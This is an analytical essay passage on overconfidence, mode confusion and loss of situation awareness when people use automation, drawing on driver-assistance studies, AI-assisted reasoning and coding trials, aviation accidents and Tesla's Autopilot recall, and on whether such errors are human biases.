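A better way to test whether people overrate their knowledge is to ask them how a system works and how sure they are of each answer. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2022) did this with new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down for a vehicle ahead. According to AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect*, the researchers tested 39 experienced drivers six times over six months. The drivers marked statements about the system as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale.

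The owners' understanding of radar cruise control improved over the six months, mostly because they learned more about what the system could not do, but they still understood it less well than another group of drivers who had received short but thorough instruction. Some owners had learned little. CarAdvice's *Study shows drivers don't understand how radar cruise control works* quotes the AAA's warning about a "potentially dangerous sub-group of over-confident drivers", who did not understand the system but were very sure that they did.

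These drivers fit the Dunning-Kruger label better than anyone in the aircraft experiment, because the researchers measured both their knowledge and their confidence in it. But a subgroup of 39 people is too small to show how common such drivers are or whether the least knowledgeable drivers are usually the most overconfident.

Larger surveys show that misunderstandings are common. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites one in which 47 per cent of owners had false beliefs about adaptive cruise control, for example that it had no difficulty with stationary vehicles. Dunning distinguishes between being misinformed, like these owners, and being uninformed, like the 25 drivers in *Preferred Sources of Information, Knowledge, and Acceptance of Automated Vehicle Systems* who were unsure whether their own car had automatic emergency braking. Being unsure is safer than being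 wrong here, because a driver who does not know whether the car will brake has a reason to do it themselves.

Feeling informed may also make people more favourable to automation. *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles* reports that people who thought they understood self-driving cars better were more supportive of them. People who scored higher on a knowledge test also tended to be more supportive, so those who felt informed were not necessarily wrong. Supporting a technology in a survey is also very different from relying on it on the road.

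For pilots, the closest evidence is the participant in Sarter and Woods's simulator study who discovered unsuspected gaps in their knowledge of the automation.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people judge the results they get when working with AI. They used the 20 law-school logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had given to people working unaided. In the first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question, rate their confidence in each answer and estimate their total score at the end. A second study added a group without AI and promised participants extra money for accurate estimates.

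| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People scored more than three points higher with ChatGPT, but overestimated their scores by nearly four points. The bottom row shows that people without AI overestimated by just as much, so ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores about equally. The second study therefore gives no sign that ChatGPT made people more overconfident, and the title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is misleading.

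People with and without AI may still overestimate their scores for different reasons. After the first study, participants guessed on average that ChatGPT alone would have got between 17 and 18 questions right, which was close to their estimate of their own assisted score. It actually averaged 13.65. Fifty-nine per cent described using it in ways that the researchers classed as showing high trust, such as pasting in the questions and accepting the replies. Many of these people probably overrated the joint result because they overrated the tool, which cannot explain why people without AI overestimated their scores.

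The model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the size of the overestimate is out of date. If a newer model got 19 of these questions right and people still guessed 17, they would underestimate their assisted score. People may still misjudge the result on harder tasks where current models make mistakes, but these two studies cannot show by how much.

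### Did the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappear?

Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the usual pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. They based this on a statistical model in which a person's estimated score depends on

(skill + bias) / noise

Bias raises everyone's estimate. If noise is 1, estimates rise in step with skill, and strong and weak performers share any overestimate. If noise is above 1, estimates follow skill less closely, and the weakest performers overestimate most. In the first study, noise was 1.01 for people using ChatGPT, compared with 1.78 for unaided people in Jansen and colleagues' study. In the second study, it was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without.

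In the raw scores, however, the pattern weakened but did not vanish. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, a statistically significant difference. ChatGPT had also made people's scores more alike. So many were tied that the "bottom quarter" contained 110 of the 246 participants. When most people score similarly with the same tool, their estimates have less difference in performance to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT might have left people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they were doing.

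ChatGPT improved people's answers but hardly changed their ability to tell which ones were right. If one picks a right and a wrong answer by the same person at random, the person will have been more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time with ChatGPT and 61 per cent without it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly also overestimated their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so this rating accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, such as the ability to use AI in practice, correlated with overestimation more weakly or not at all.

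The researchers did not test what participants knew about AI, so this does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Some people rate themselves highly on everything and would tend to report both a good understanding of AI and a high score. Fernandes and colleagues also noted that people with little knowledge may overrate their AI literacy. If so, the result would be an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect rather than the reversal Aalto University described.

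### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them in their ordinary work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared perceived and measured benefits in a randomised trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.

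For each task, the programmers first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, using the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI banned) − 1

The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20 per cent, but AI had actually increased the time by 19 per cent.

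The measured times came from the programmers' own records, so their general impression contradicted what they had written down task by task. The discrepancy was hard for them to notice because they did each task only once, and someone who does a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. A pilot who misunderstands a mode may find out when the aircraft does something unexpected, but a programmer can misjudge their speed for months without any such surprise.

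This is not good evidence of a Dunning-Kruger effect. The programmers were all experienced, and the main comparison does not show whether the least skilled were most mistaken. Experts in economics and machine learning, who did none of the tasks, predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent and were even further off. The programmers seem to have overestimated the tools as others did, and using the tools did little to correct this.

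In an article about how it presents its findings, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than that AI slows programmers down. The figures support this, because the plausible range for the true effect was 2 to 39 per cent more time. The slowdown could have been tiny, but the 20 per cent saving that programmers estimated was well outside the range.

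The slowdown itself is now out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the real savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The follow-up therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most.

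METR did not report a new comparison of perceived and measured speed, so it is unclear whether programmers have become better at judging the benefit. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. Both can be true, since people may use AI for low-value tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart.

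Some evidence suggests that respondents exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It found public examples of the work in two cases and judged both claims too high. But seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the typical answer, and subtracting the error found in 2025 would not correct the survey, because both the tools and the people were different.

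### Koch's four variables

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviewed research of this kind and argued against the common claim that AI simply makes the Dunning-Kruger effect stronger. The original effect concerns two variables, a person's competence and their opinion of it. Koch proposed four: the quality of the output, the person's understanding, their opinion of their ability, and their calibration.

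When people work unaided, the quality of their output usually reflects their understanding. A beginner's essay reads like the work of a beginner, which gives the writer some idea of their level. With AI, a beginner can produce an essay that reads like an expert's. Koch predicted that AI will improve people's output more than their understanding, that people will judge themselves by the output, and that their calibration will therefore get worse or fail to improve.

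There is good evidence that a tool can improve people's output without improving their understanding. Koch cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, some of whom practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot. They did 48 per cent better than other students during practice, but 17 per cent worse on a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning improved practice results by 127 per cent and avoided much of the later harm. The harm therefore depended on how the tool worked.

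The evidence that AI worsens calibration is weaker. Koch illustrates the first ChatGPT study with a chart in which AI widens the gap between actual and estimated scores, but the second study found almost the same gap with and without AI. Koch's prediction allows for this result because it says that calibration may merely fail to improve, but this also makes the prediction hard to disprove. The METR trial does not fully fit either, because if people judge themselves by their output, programmers who took longer to finish their tasks should have noticed that they were not working faster.

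Koch offered the four variables as a working model and acknowledged that many of the studies examined only parts of it. Most of the evidence came from logic questions, mathematics lessons and surveys of office workers. In one of those surveys, of 319 people, those who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities more actively checked and directed its work. Confidence in one's own skill may therefore help people catch an AI's mistakes, as well as lead them to reject its good advice. The survey relied on self-reports, so it does not show whether the confident workers were as able as they thought.

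## Whether the three are biases and how they combine

### The case for the label

Overrating one's own work is an error of judgement, so it is natural to call a tendency to do so a bias. Some writers also apply the term to mode confusion and loss of situation awareness. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, divides the biases that affect AI systems into systemic, statistical and human ones. It lists both phenomena, along with the Dunning-Kruger effect, as human biases of individuals.

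A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency of judgement to depart from a stated standard. The word "systematic" excludes random error. A pilot who guesses the altitude 300 feet too high as often as 300 feet too low is inaccurate but not biased, while a pilot who nearly always guesses 300 feet too low is biased. With this definition, the case for the label runs as follows:

1. A person has a cognitive bias if their judgement tends to depart from a standard in a systematic way.
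2. In all three phenomena, people's judgement departs from the facts about the machine, the situation or their own performance.
3. These departures are systematic, because they recur in similar conditions.
4. The tendency to make them belongs to the person.
5. Therefore all three are human biases.

### When the display is wrong

Suppose a pilot is climbing towards 5,000 feet. The annunciator shows that altitude capture is armed, but because of an electrical fault it is not. The pilot expects the aircraft to level off and is surprised when it climbs through 5,000 feet. The pilot's belief was false, but the reasoning was sound, because the annunciator had always been reliable and nothing suggested a fault. A colleague who distrusted the annunciator on a whim would have reached the right conclusion through worse reasoning.

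The example shows why a definition of bias needs an explicit standard. Schwartz and colleagues define a cognitive bias as a departure from "rational judgement and decision-making", and by that standard this pilot is not biased. If the standard is the truth, the pilot did depart from it. But if the display is wrong in the same way on every flight, the systematic error is in the display.

In most of the accidents described earlier, the displays were correct. The annunciator of Asiana 214 showed HOLD, for instance, but the pilot misunderstood what HOLD did. The thought experiment therefore shows only that mode confusion can occur without bias. A pilot who ignores every sign that contradicts the mode they believe is active does show confirmation bias, but that bias is then part of the cause of the mode confusion.

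The Dunning-Kruger effect is also hard to classify as a bias by the standard of rationality, because people can reason soundly and still overestimate how well they did when they did badly, as in Jansen and colleagues' model. The effect is clearly a departure from accuracy, but whether it is also a failure of reasoning depends on its cause, which is disputed.

### Errors without a fixed direction

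A bias normally pushes judgement in one direction, but mode confusion can produce errors in either. The Asiana pilot believed that the automation was controlling the speed when it was not, while Degani, driving in the rain, believed that his cruise control was not controlling the speed when it soon would be. Many people can make the same error with a single design, as thirteen of the twenty pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study did when they misunderstood the autothrottle. But that pattern comes from the autothrottle and is not evidence of a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate what machines are doing.

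Loss of situation awareness is a state rather than a bias, and it has many possible causes, including overload, fatigue, distraction and a display that omits the terrain. Sarter and Woods considered situation awareness "just a label" for a variety of mental processes, such as controlling one's attention and keeping track of several developing problems. Schwartz and colleagues define loss of situation awareness more narrowly, as what happens when automation leaves people unprepared to take back control. Because this definition includes automation as the cause, it excludes a crew that is overloaded while flying by hand.

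*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) goes further and argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On this view, the pilots near Cali, their chart and their navigation computer lost it together. That describes well how the wrong beacon came to be selected. But investigators still have to ask what each pilot believed, because only the pilots could have decided to stop the descent.

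The Dunning-Kruger effect is the only one of the three that psychologists proposed as a tendency of judgement. People overrate their own ability, and the least skilled should do so most. If the statistical objection is right, the least skilled have no special lack of insight, and they rate themselves above average just as everyone else tends to. That would still be a bias, but lack of skill would not be its cause.

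### One pilot, two interfaces

The remaining premise is that the tendency belongs to the person. Suppose a pilot regularly flies two aircraft that differ only in how they display a descent. In one, the number 33 can mean an angle of 3.3 degrees or a rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and a small label elsewhere shows which. The other shows the units beside the number. Over a year, the pilot enters the wrong kind of descent three times in the first aircraft and never in the second.

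The pilot has the same memory, training and care in both aircraft, so these alone cannot explain the difference. Nor can the aircraft's design alone explain the error, since a colleague could fly the aircraft with the ambiguous number for a year without a mistake. The error depends on both the pilot and the aircraft, which is why Sarter and Woods call mode error "inherently a human-machine system breakdown".

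Evidence from outside thought experiments supports the same conclusion. Woods and Sarter cite the representation effect, a well-replicated finding that how a problem is presented affects how well people do on it, even when the problem is formally the same. Something similar happened to pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed at an airline that was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, which required different formats for some entries. The pilots made 54 reports of trouble entering data, mostly because one version rejected an entry that another accepted. The same habit worked in one aircraft and failed in another, although these were not mode errors.

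A defender of the label "bias" can reply that many personal traits appear only with certain equipment. Colour blindness causes a driver no mistakes when signals differ in shape, yet it is still a trait of the driver. Recognised biases also need a trigger. Anchoring pulls people's estimates towards a number they have just seen, so it cannot occur without a number.

A problem that depends on a machine may still be a bias. But anchoring affects estimates of many unrelated things, and a colour-blind driver is colour-blind in every car, whereas mode confusion may disappear when the same person changes machines. The person contributes to mode confusion mainly through ordinary limits of memory and attention and through what they have learned about that machine.

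Kahn and colleagues describe automation bias as a cognitive bias that "emerges from the interaction" between a person and an AI system, so it needs a machine, as mode confusion and loss of situation awareness do. But there is more reason to call it a bias than the other two, because it has a constant direction, towards relying too much on the system, and it appears with systems as different as missile batteries and accounting software.

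### What the operator contributes

People differ in how easily they fall into these errors. In Sarter and Woods's survey of 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300, 54 per cent of those new to highly automated cockpits agreed that the aircraft still had modes and features they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of the 19 who had flown such cockpits before. These are self-reports, so some of the difference may be in confidence rather than knowledge.

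The simulator study tested knowledge directly. If a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system changes mode by itself to keep the aircraft at a safe speed. Nine of the fourteen experienced pilots could explain this, but none of the six trainees could. Knowledge therefore gives some protection, and people can acquire it. But this knowledge is specific to a particular kind of machine, so the error again depends on both the person and the machine.

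Uber's test operator in Tempe had a duty to watch the road, and she can be at fault for not doing so whether or not she had a bias, because neglecting a duty does not require a systematic error of judgement. A pilot who consistently overestimates their own skill may have a bias without neglecting any duty.

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" implies criticism. Thomas Kelly distinguishes a critical sense from a neutral one, in which even a coin can be biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against adding the neutral sense. Either way, people who read in an accident report that a pilot was biased will probably take it as criticism.

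### What the label changes

Calling an error a human bias encourages investigators to look no further than the person who made it. Woods and Sarter collected designers' responses to evidence that crews and automation had failed to work together. Some said that the system had "performed as designed", and others called the crew's behaviour "erratic". Both descriptions can be accurate even when poor design contributed to the accident. A system can work exactly as its designers intended and still confuse a competent pilot, whose behaviour may then look erratic to someone who does not know what the pilot believed.

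Accident statistics can mislead in the same way. Woods and Sarter noted that human performance contributes to about 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, and that some people conclude from this that the human element should be removed or more tightly controlled. But design may have contributed to many of the same mishaps, so the figure does not show that people were the only cause. Kahn and colleagues quote a similar complaint from David Zipper, a transport researcher, about the widely repeated claim that human error is solely responsible for 94 per cent of American road crashes. Zipper objected that blaming road users implies that nobody else could have prevented the crashes.

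Hindsight makes it easier to blame the operator. After an accident, reviewers know which reading mattered and wonder how the crew could have missed it. The crew saw that reading among many others, before anyone knew it was important.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, held researchers partly responsible when courts accuse practitioners of losing awareness, because researchers had counted such losses and treated them as causes. He called it "an ethical cop-out" for researchers to say that such terms are only working tools. His criticism concerns how people use the concept and does not show that measuring awareness in a simulator is mistaken.

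Woods and Sarter warned that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" achieves nothing, because accidents have several contributors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". For the Asiana 214 accident, the NTSB likewise listed both the crew's mismanagement and the complexity of the automation.

Calling these problems biases can help either side in a liability dispute. A manufacturer can cite a human bias to argue that the driver was at fault, and the driver can answer that the manufacturer should have designed for a common and well-known bias. US regulators attributed several fatal Tesla crashes partly to "foreseeable driver misuse", a phrase that supports both arguments because it attributes the misuse to the driver but implies that the company could have expected it. In its recall notice, Tesla conceded that the controls on its Autosteer function might not be enough to prevent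 misuse.

The label also affects the choice of remedy. People who see a bias tend to recommend warnings and training, while people who see a bad interface tend to recommend a new one, though neither remedy follows automatically from the diagnosis. Schwartz and colleagues caution that making people aware of a bias does not ensure that they can control it, and they recommend studying AI systems together with the people and organisations around them. If each contributor to an accident was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so the best remedy is the one that most reliably removes a contributor, whoever was to blame.

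### How one error can lead to another

Whatever they are called, the three can feed one another. Take a pilot who does not know that turning the altitude knob during altitude capture starts a descent with the engines at idle, as it did on the early A320:

1. The pilot does not realise that this knowledge is missing.
2. The pilot therefore turns the knob without expecting the mode to change.
3. Expecting no change, the pilot does not look at the annunciator.
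4. The pilot now has a false picture of what the aircraft is doing and where it will be in a minute.

There is some evidence that pilots are unaware of gaps in their knowledge, since those in Sarter and Woods's simulator had more trouble than the survey had suggested. Studies of doctors using automated devices in operating rooms gave similar results. However, Sarter and Woods surveyed one group of pilots and tested another, and they did not ask those in the simulator how confident they were. In the survey, 45 per cent of pilots agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Many pilots evidently know that they have gaps in their knowledge, but may not know what those gaps are.

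This unawareness is not necessarily a Dunning-Kruger effect. Sarter and Woods found signs of it especially in experienced pilots, and they noted that experts do not always judge their own knowledge accurately. To show a Dunning-Kruger effect, they would have had to find that the pilots who knew least overestimated their knowledge most.

There is good evidence that gaps in knowledge lead to wrong expectations, and this almost follows from logic, since pilots cannot use a rule they do not know to predict a mode change. Sarter and Woods asked twenty pilots what the annunciator would show for the autothrottle during take-off. Only five named both of the main indications, twelve named one and three named neither. Only five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available.

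The claim that pilots do not look at the annunciator because they expect no change is mostly inference. Sarter and Woods reasoned that pilots do not watch it continuously, so they must predict a change to look at the right moment. They suggested that the pilot at Bangalore "may not have closely monitored" the display for this reason, but flight recorders do not record where a pilot was looking. Even looking may not be enough, as with the simulator pilots who were slow to notice the glideslope failure.

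The final step is partly true by definition, because the mode is part of the situation. Accidents provide evidence that the error can spread further. The crew of the *John S. McCain* misunderstood which station controlled the steering, and then lost track of their ship's movement relative to the tanker. But a missed mode change doesn't always spread this way, since a pilot who keeps checking the airspeed can notice that something is wrong without knowing the mode.

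The whole sequence is less certain than any one step. If each of the four steps occurs in 70 per cent of the cases in which the previous one did, all four occur in 24 per cent of cases (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Sarter and Woods tested parts of the sequence with separate tasks and questions, and did not trace one pilot's error through all four steps.

The sequence can also sustain itself. If the display gives weak feedback and nothing goes wrong, the pilot has no reason to suspect a gap in their understanding.

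Loss of situation awareness can also lead to mode confusion. In Sarter and Woods's reading of the Bangalore accident, the pilot did not realise that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, so he did not know that the system had begun to capture that altitude. If so, he had lost track of the situation before he became confused about the mode. Even a pilot who knew the rule about the altitude knob could have made the same mistake.

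## What reduces these errors

Even a pilot who knows the rule about the altitude knob can forget it at the wrong moment, so the surest remedy is to remove the hazard from the design. Airbus did this after the Bangalore crash by changing the A320 so that turning the knob during altitude capture no longer starts a descent at idle. No experiment is needed to show that a modified aircraft cannot repeat that sequence. Most other remedies change what people see, practise or know, and their effect on error rates has to be measured.

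### Fewer modes and clearer displays

A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). They also found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the flight plan. With fewer modes, pilots would have fewer such rules to learn, but they would also lose functions that some airlines want.

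Designers can instead keep the modes and make mode errors harmless. Aviation Today (2005) advised makers of small multi-purpose cockpit displays to analyse what a pilot might enter in every mode and ensure that no mode error could create a hazard. Model checking does this analysis exhaustively for a design before it is built.

Displays can have modes too. A navigation map set to Track Up shows the direction of travel at the top of the screen, while one set to North Up shows north there. If the aircraft is flying south, mountains to the north are at the bottom of the first map and the top of the second. According to Aviation Today, confusion between the two may have contributed to the crash of a Thai Airways A310 in Nepal after the crew abandoned a landing. Removing one setting would prevent the confusion, but pilots have a use for both because Track Up matches the view ahead and North Up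 matches most charts.

Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposed an extra "interpreter" display that would show in simple graphics what the automatic flight system is doing and will do next. In the "kill the capture" case, the main clue on the annunciator was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared. An interpreter display could have shown the aircraft climbing through 5,000 feet with nothing to stop it. The captain would still have had to look at the display, but not to work out the consequence.

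Mumaw reports that a handful of earlier redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion and errors, and also describes initial tests of the interpreter display. In a separate experiment with 20 participants, 12 of them qualified pilots, participants' eyes rested on a restyled annunciator for less time and they reported a lower workload. This shows that the new style was easier to read, but it may or may not reduce mode errors. None of these results measures errors in airline service.

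Cockpit interfaces have nevertheless changed little, even on the newest jets, which Mumaw blames on economics. Pilots can move between similar models without full retraining if the models share a type rating, and a new interface could jeopardize that shared rating. It would also add to training costs and might make the aircraft harder to certify. The proposal is therefore for a supplementary display that airlines could add to existing cockpits.

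### Alerts for dangerous combinations

Modes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. On Asiana 214, HOLD did no harm as long as the autopilot was controlling the speed. A simple alert for the dangerous combination might sound when all of these conditions were met:

- The autothrottle is in HOLD.
- The autopilot is off.
- The engines are at idle.
- The aircraft is between 500 and 100 feet above the ground.

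At San Francisco, this alert would have sounded at about 500 feet, when the speed was still on target, whereas the instructor called out "speed" at about 90 feet. The lower limit is necessary because pilots normally reduce thrust to idle just before touchdown. This rule is only an illustration, and its value would depend on how often the alert sounded on safe approaches. Adding a fifth condition, that the speed must already be too low, would reduce false alarms but delay the alert.

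Eric Geiselman and colleagues have proposed cockpit logic that takes account of context in a similar way. Innovations Report's *Better User Interface Design Could Mitigate “Automation Addiction” and Other Flying Errors* describes their designs as prototypes and reports no measured effect. One of their cases is Northwest 188, whose crew flew past their destination in 2009. A pilot had entered a wrong radio frequency, which cut the crew off from the controllers who could have alerted them.

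Tesla's own analysis of its Full Self-Driving system gives a rough estimate of what a better alert could achieve. The system is supposed to detect when glare or other conditions impair its cameras and warn the driver, but NHTSA found crashes in which it missed the problem or warned too late. Tesla concluded that an improved detector might have affected three of the nine incidents the agency had identified. NHTSA has since moved to a fuller engineering analysis covering more than three million cars, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

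Each added alert also draws attention away from the others, and the crew of Air France 447 already had too many. Another alert would have helped only if it had identified the underlying fault or replaced several existing ones.

### Leaving people part of the job

Intermediate automation leaves some decisions or actions to the operator. It reduced the delay after a failure in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, but Onnasch and colleagues found no level that avoided the trade-off between routine performance and recovery. The best level therefore depends on how often the automation fails and how serious the errors are.

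Suppose that operators who receive advice from a program make the wrong decision in 4 per cent of cases when the program works and in 20 per cent when it fails. If the program acts by itself, the error rates are 2 per cent and 50 per cent. With *f* as the share of cases in which the program fails, the more automated version produces fewer errors if

0.02 × (1 − f) > 0.30 × f

This holds when *f* is below about 6 per cent. If an error after a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, the threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent. These figures are invented, and the 50 per cent is held fixed. But operators may respond worse as failures become rarer, as Bainbridge warned, so a more reliable program could make each failure more dangerous.

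Some designs could keep people involved while still assisting them. NHTSA criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to steer alongside it. A car that allowed shared steering would keep the driver's hands and attention on the task, though the steering might be less precise. The evidence from partially automated driving is too mixed to predict how much safer such a car would be.

Regular manual practice addresses the loss of skill, which is another part of the out-of-the-loop problem. The NTSB thought more practice could have helped the crew of Asiana 214, and the BEA thought the same about the crew of Air France 447. Each agency made an informed judgement about a single accident and did not compare crews who practised with crews who did not.

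What pilots practise also matters. Practising visual approaches by hand would have been relevant at San Francisco, but would have done little to prepare the Air France crew for flying in thin air at 35,000 feet with no reliable airspeed, which they needed to practise in a simulator. Hand flying on a passenger flight also adds to both pilots' workload, which can reduce situation awareness. Airlines therefore have reason to choose quiet flights and good weather for it, even though a real takeover is likely to happen in worse conditions.

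### Watching the driver

Cars usually monitor drivers with either a torque sensor or a camera. A torque sensor detects the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel, so it can miss a driver who is holding the wheel while looking at a phone. A camera can detect where the driver is looking, but only if it has a clear view of the face.

Neither method measures whether the driver understands the traffic. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can have their eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". In Endsley's terms, the camera checks one condition for perception, but not comprehension or projection. It can still catch drivers who look away for a long time, as those in several of the fatal crashes did. But a driver may take the absence of a warning as a sign that they are paying enough attention.

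### The Tesla recall

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes two months of meetings between the regulator and Tesla before Tesla filed its recall on 12 December 2023. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and the remedy was a software update. Kahn and colleagues list the changes: more prominent visual alerts, simpler ways to switch Autosteer on and off, extra checks when the driver switches it on, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Tesla gave drivers a written summary but did not require them to read it or take any training.

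NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars that had received the software update by the end of 2025, or 98.8 per cent of recalled cars. This figure does not measure whether the update changed drivers' behaviour.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy worked, after identifying 20 crashes of cars that already had the update (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had released that seemed to address the same concerns.

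NHTSA's own tests are the most direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This result does not show how well the update worked when the camera could see the driver.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of the kind it was meant to address. They do not show whether it reduced the crash rate, because there is no published figure for how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. A good study would compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads. Comparing cars with and without the update would be difficult, because about 90 per cent had it by the end of March 2024.

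Fortune reported that, as part of the inquiry, NHTSA also asked Tesla how the remedy dealt with mode confusion, in which drivers are unsure whether Autopilot is on. More alerts about inattention would not help a driver who is looking at the road but wrongly believes the car is steering.

In 2026 there is still no public sign that NHTSA has decided whether the remedy was adequate. CBT News, reporting on a later investigation of Full Self-Driving, listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems already under investigation. According to Electrek (2026), a California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and Tesla stopped using it there. TechSpot reports that Tesla has also discontinued Autopilot as a standard option in the United States and Canada. A clearer name may prevent some false expectations among new buyers, but it does not change the software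 in the recalled cars.

Outsiders also have trouble learning from individual crashes. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a motorway in Missouri in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Carmakers must report a crash to NHTSA if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla reported this one but blacked out the account of what happened, so the public cannot tell whether the car warned the driver or whether the system contributed to the crash.

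### Feedback and the debugging experiment

People who misjudge their own competence need feedback that shows where they were wrong. Everyday use often does not provide it, as METR's trial with programmers showed. Timing comparable tasks with and without a tool is a simple way to check whether it saves time. However, feedback can reduce errors in self-assessment without improving overall accuracy, as the tutorial that He and colleagues tried in 2023 did.

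Another approach is training that shows people where the tool goes wrong. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. Participants gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer with ten influential words highlighted, and could change their minds. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set.

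In between, three of the four groups "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected its highlights, said whether its answer was right, and then received feedback. One group saw the AI's weaknesses first, one saw its strengths first, and one saw the reviews in random order. The fourth group, the control, judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| Average before and after | All three debugging groups | Weaknesses first |
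|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

The training seemed to make people rely on the AI less without helping them to recognise its mistakes. In the group that saw the weaknesses first, people became much more likely to reject good advice. They would have scored 80 per cent by accepting every answer from the AI, so this was under-reliance.

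He and colleagues suggested that a bad first impression was to blame, but the evidence for this is weak. The order of the reviews made no statistically significant difference. The change from the first ten reviews to the last ten also did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the control group. The drop in accuracy may therefore have had little to do with debugging. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on a study planned for 30, so they may have been tired.

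The choice of examples could also have misled people. The AI was wrong about four of the eight reviews during debugging, but only two in ten in the main task. Someone who took the training as a fair sample would conclude that the AI was right only half the time. Trainers should show enough failures for people to recognise them, and also say how much rarer they are in normal use.

The participants also underestimated the AI even before debugging, thinking it had been right about roughly six reviews in ten when it had been right about eight. Training that exposes failures makes more sense for people who trust a tool too much, such as the car owners who believed that adaptive cruise control had no difficulty with stationary vehicles.

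The weakest quarter of participants underestimated the AI most, putting it at 4.7 out of 10, while the strongest quarter put it at 6.9. This might be related to the Dunning-Kruger effect, according to He and colleagues. But people who reject a good adviser will tend to score badly and to think the adviser is poor, so the result does not show that lack of skill caused the misjudgement.

Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Drivers who switch to a car with a less capable system may therefore need training, even after years of using driver assistance.

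### Testing what users know

Drivers do not have to pass a test before they use driver assistance, or after an update changes how it works. Kahn and colleagues recommend creating and maintaining qualification standards for users' understanding. Such standards could address the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which NHTSA called a "critical safety gap" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

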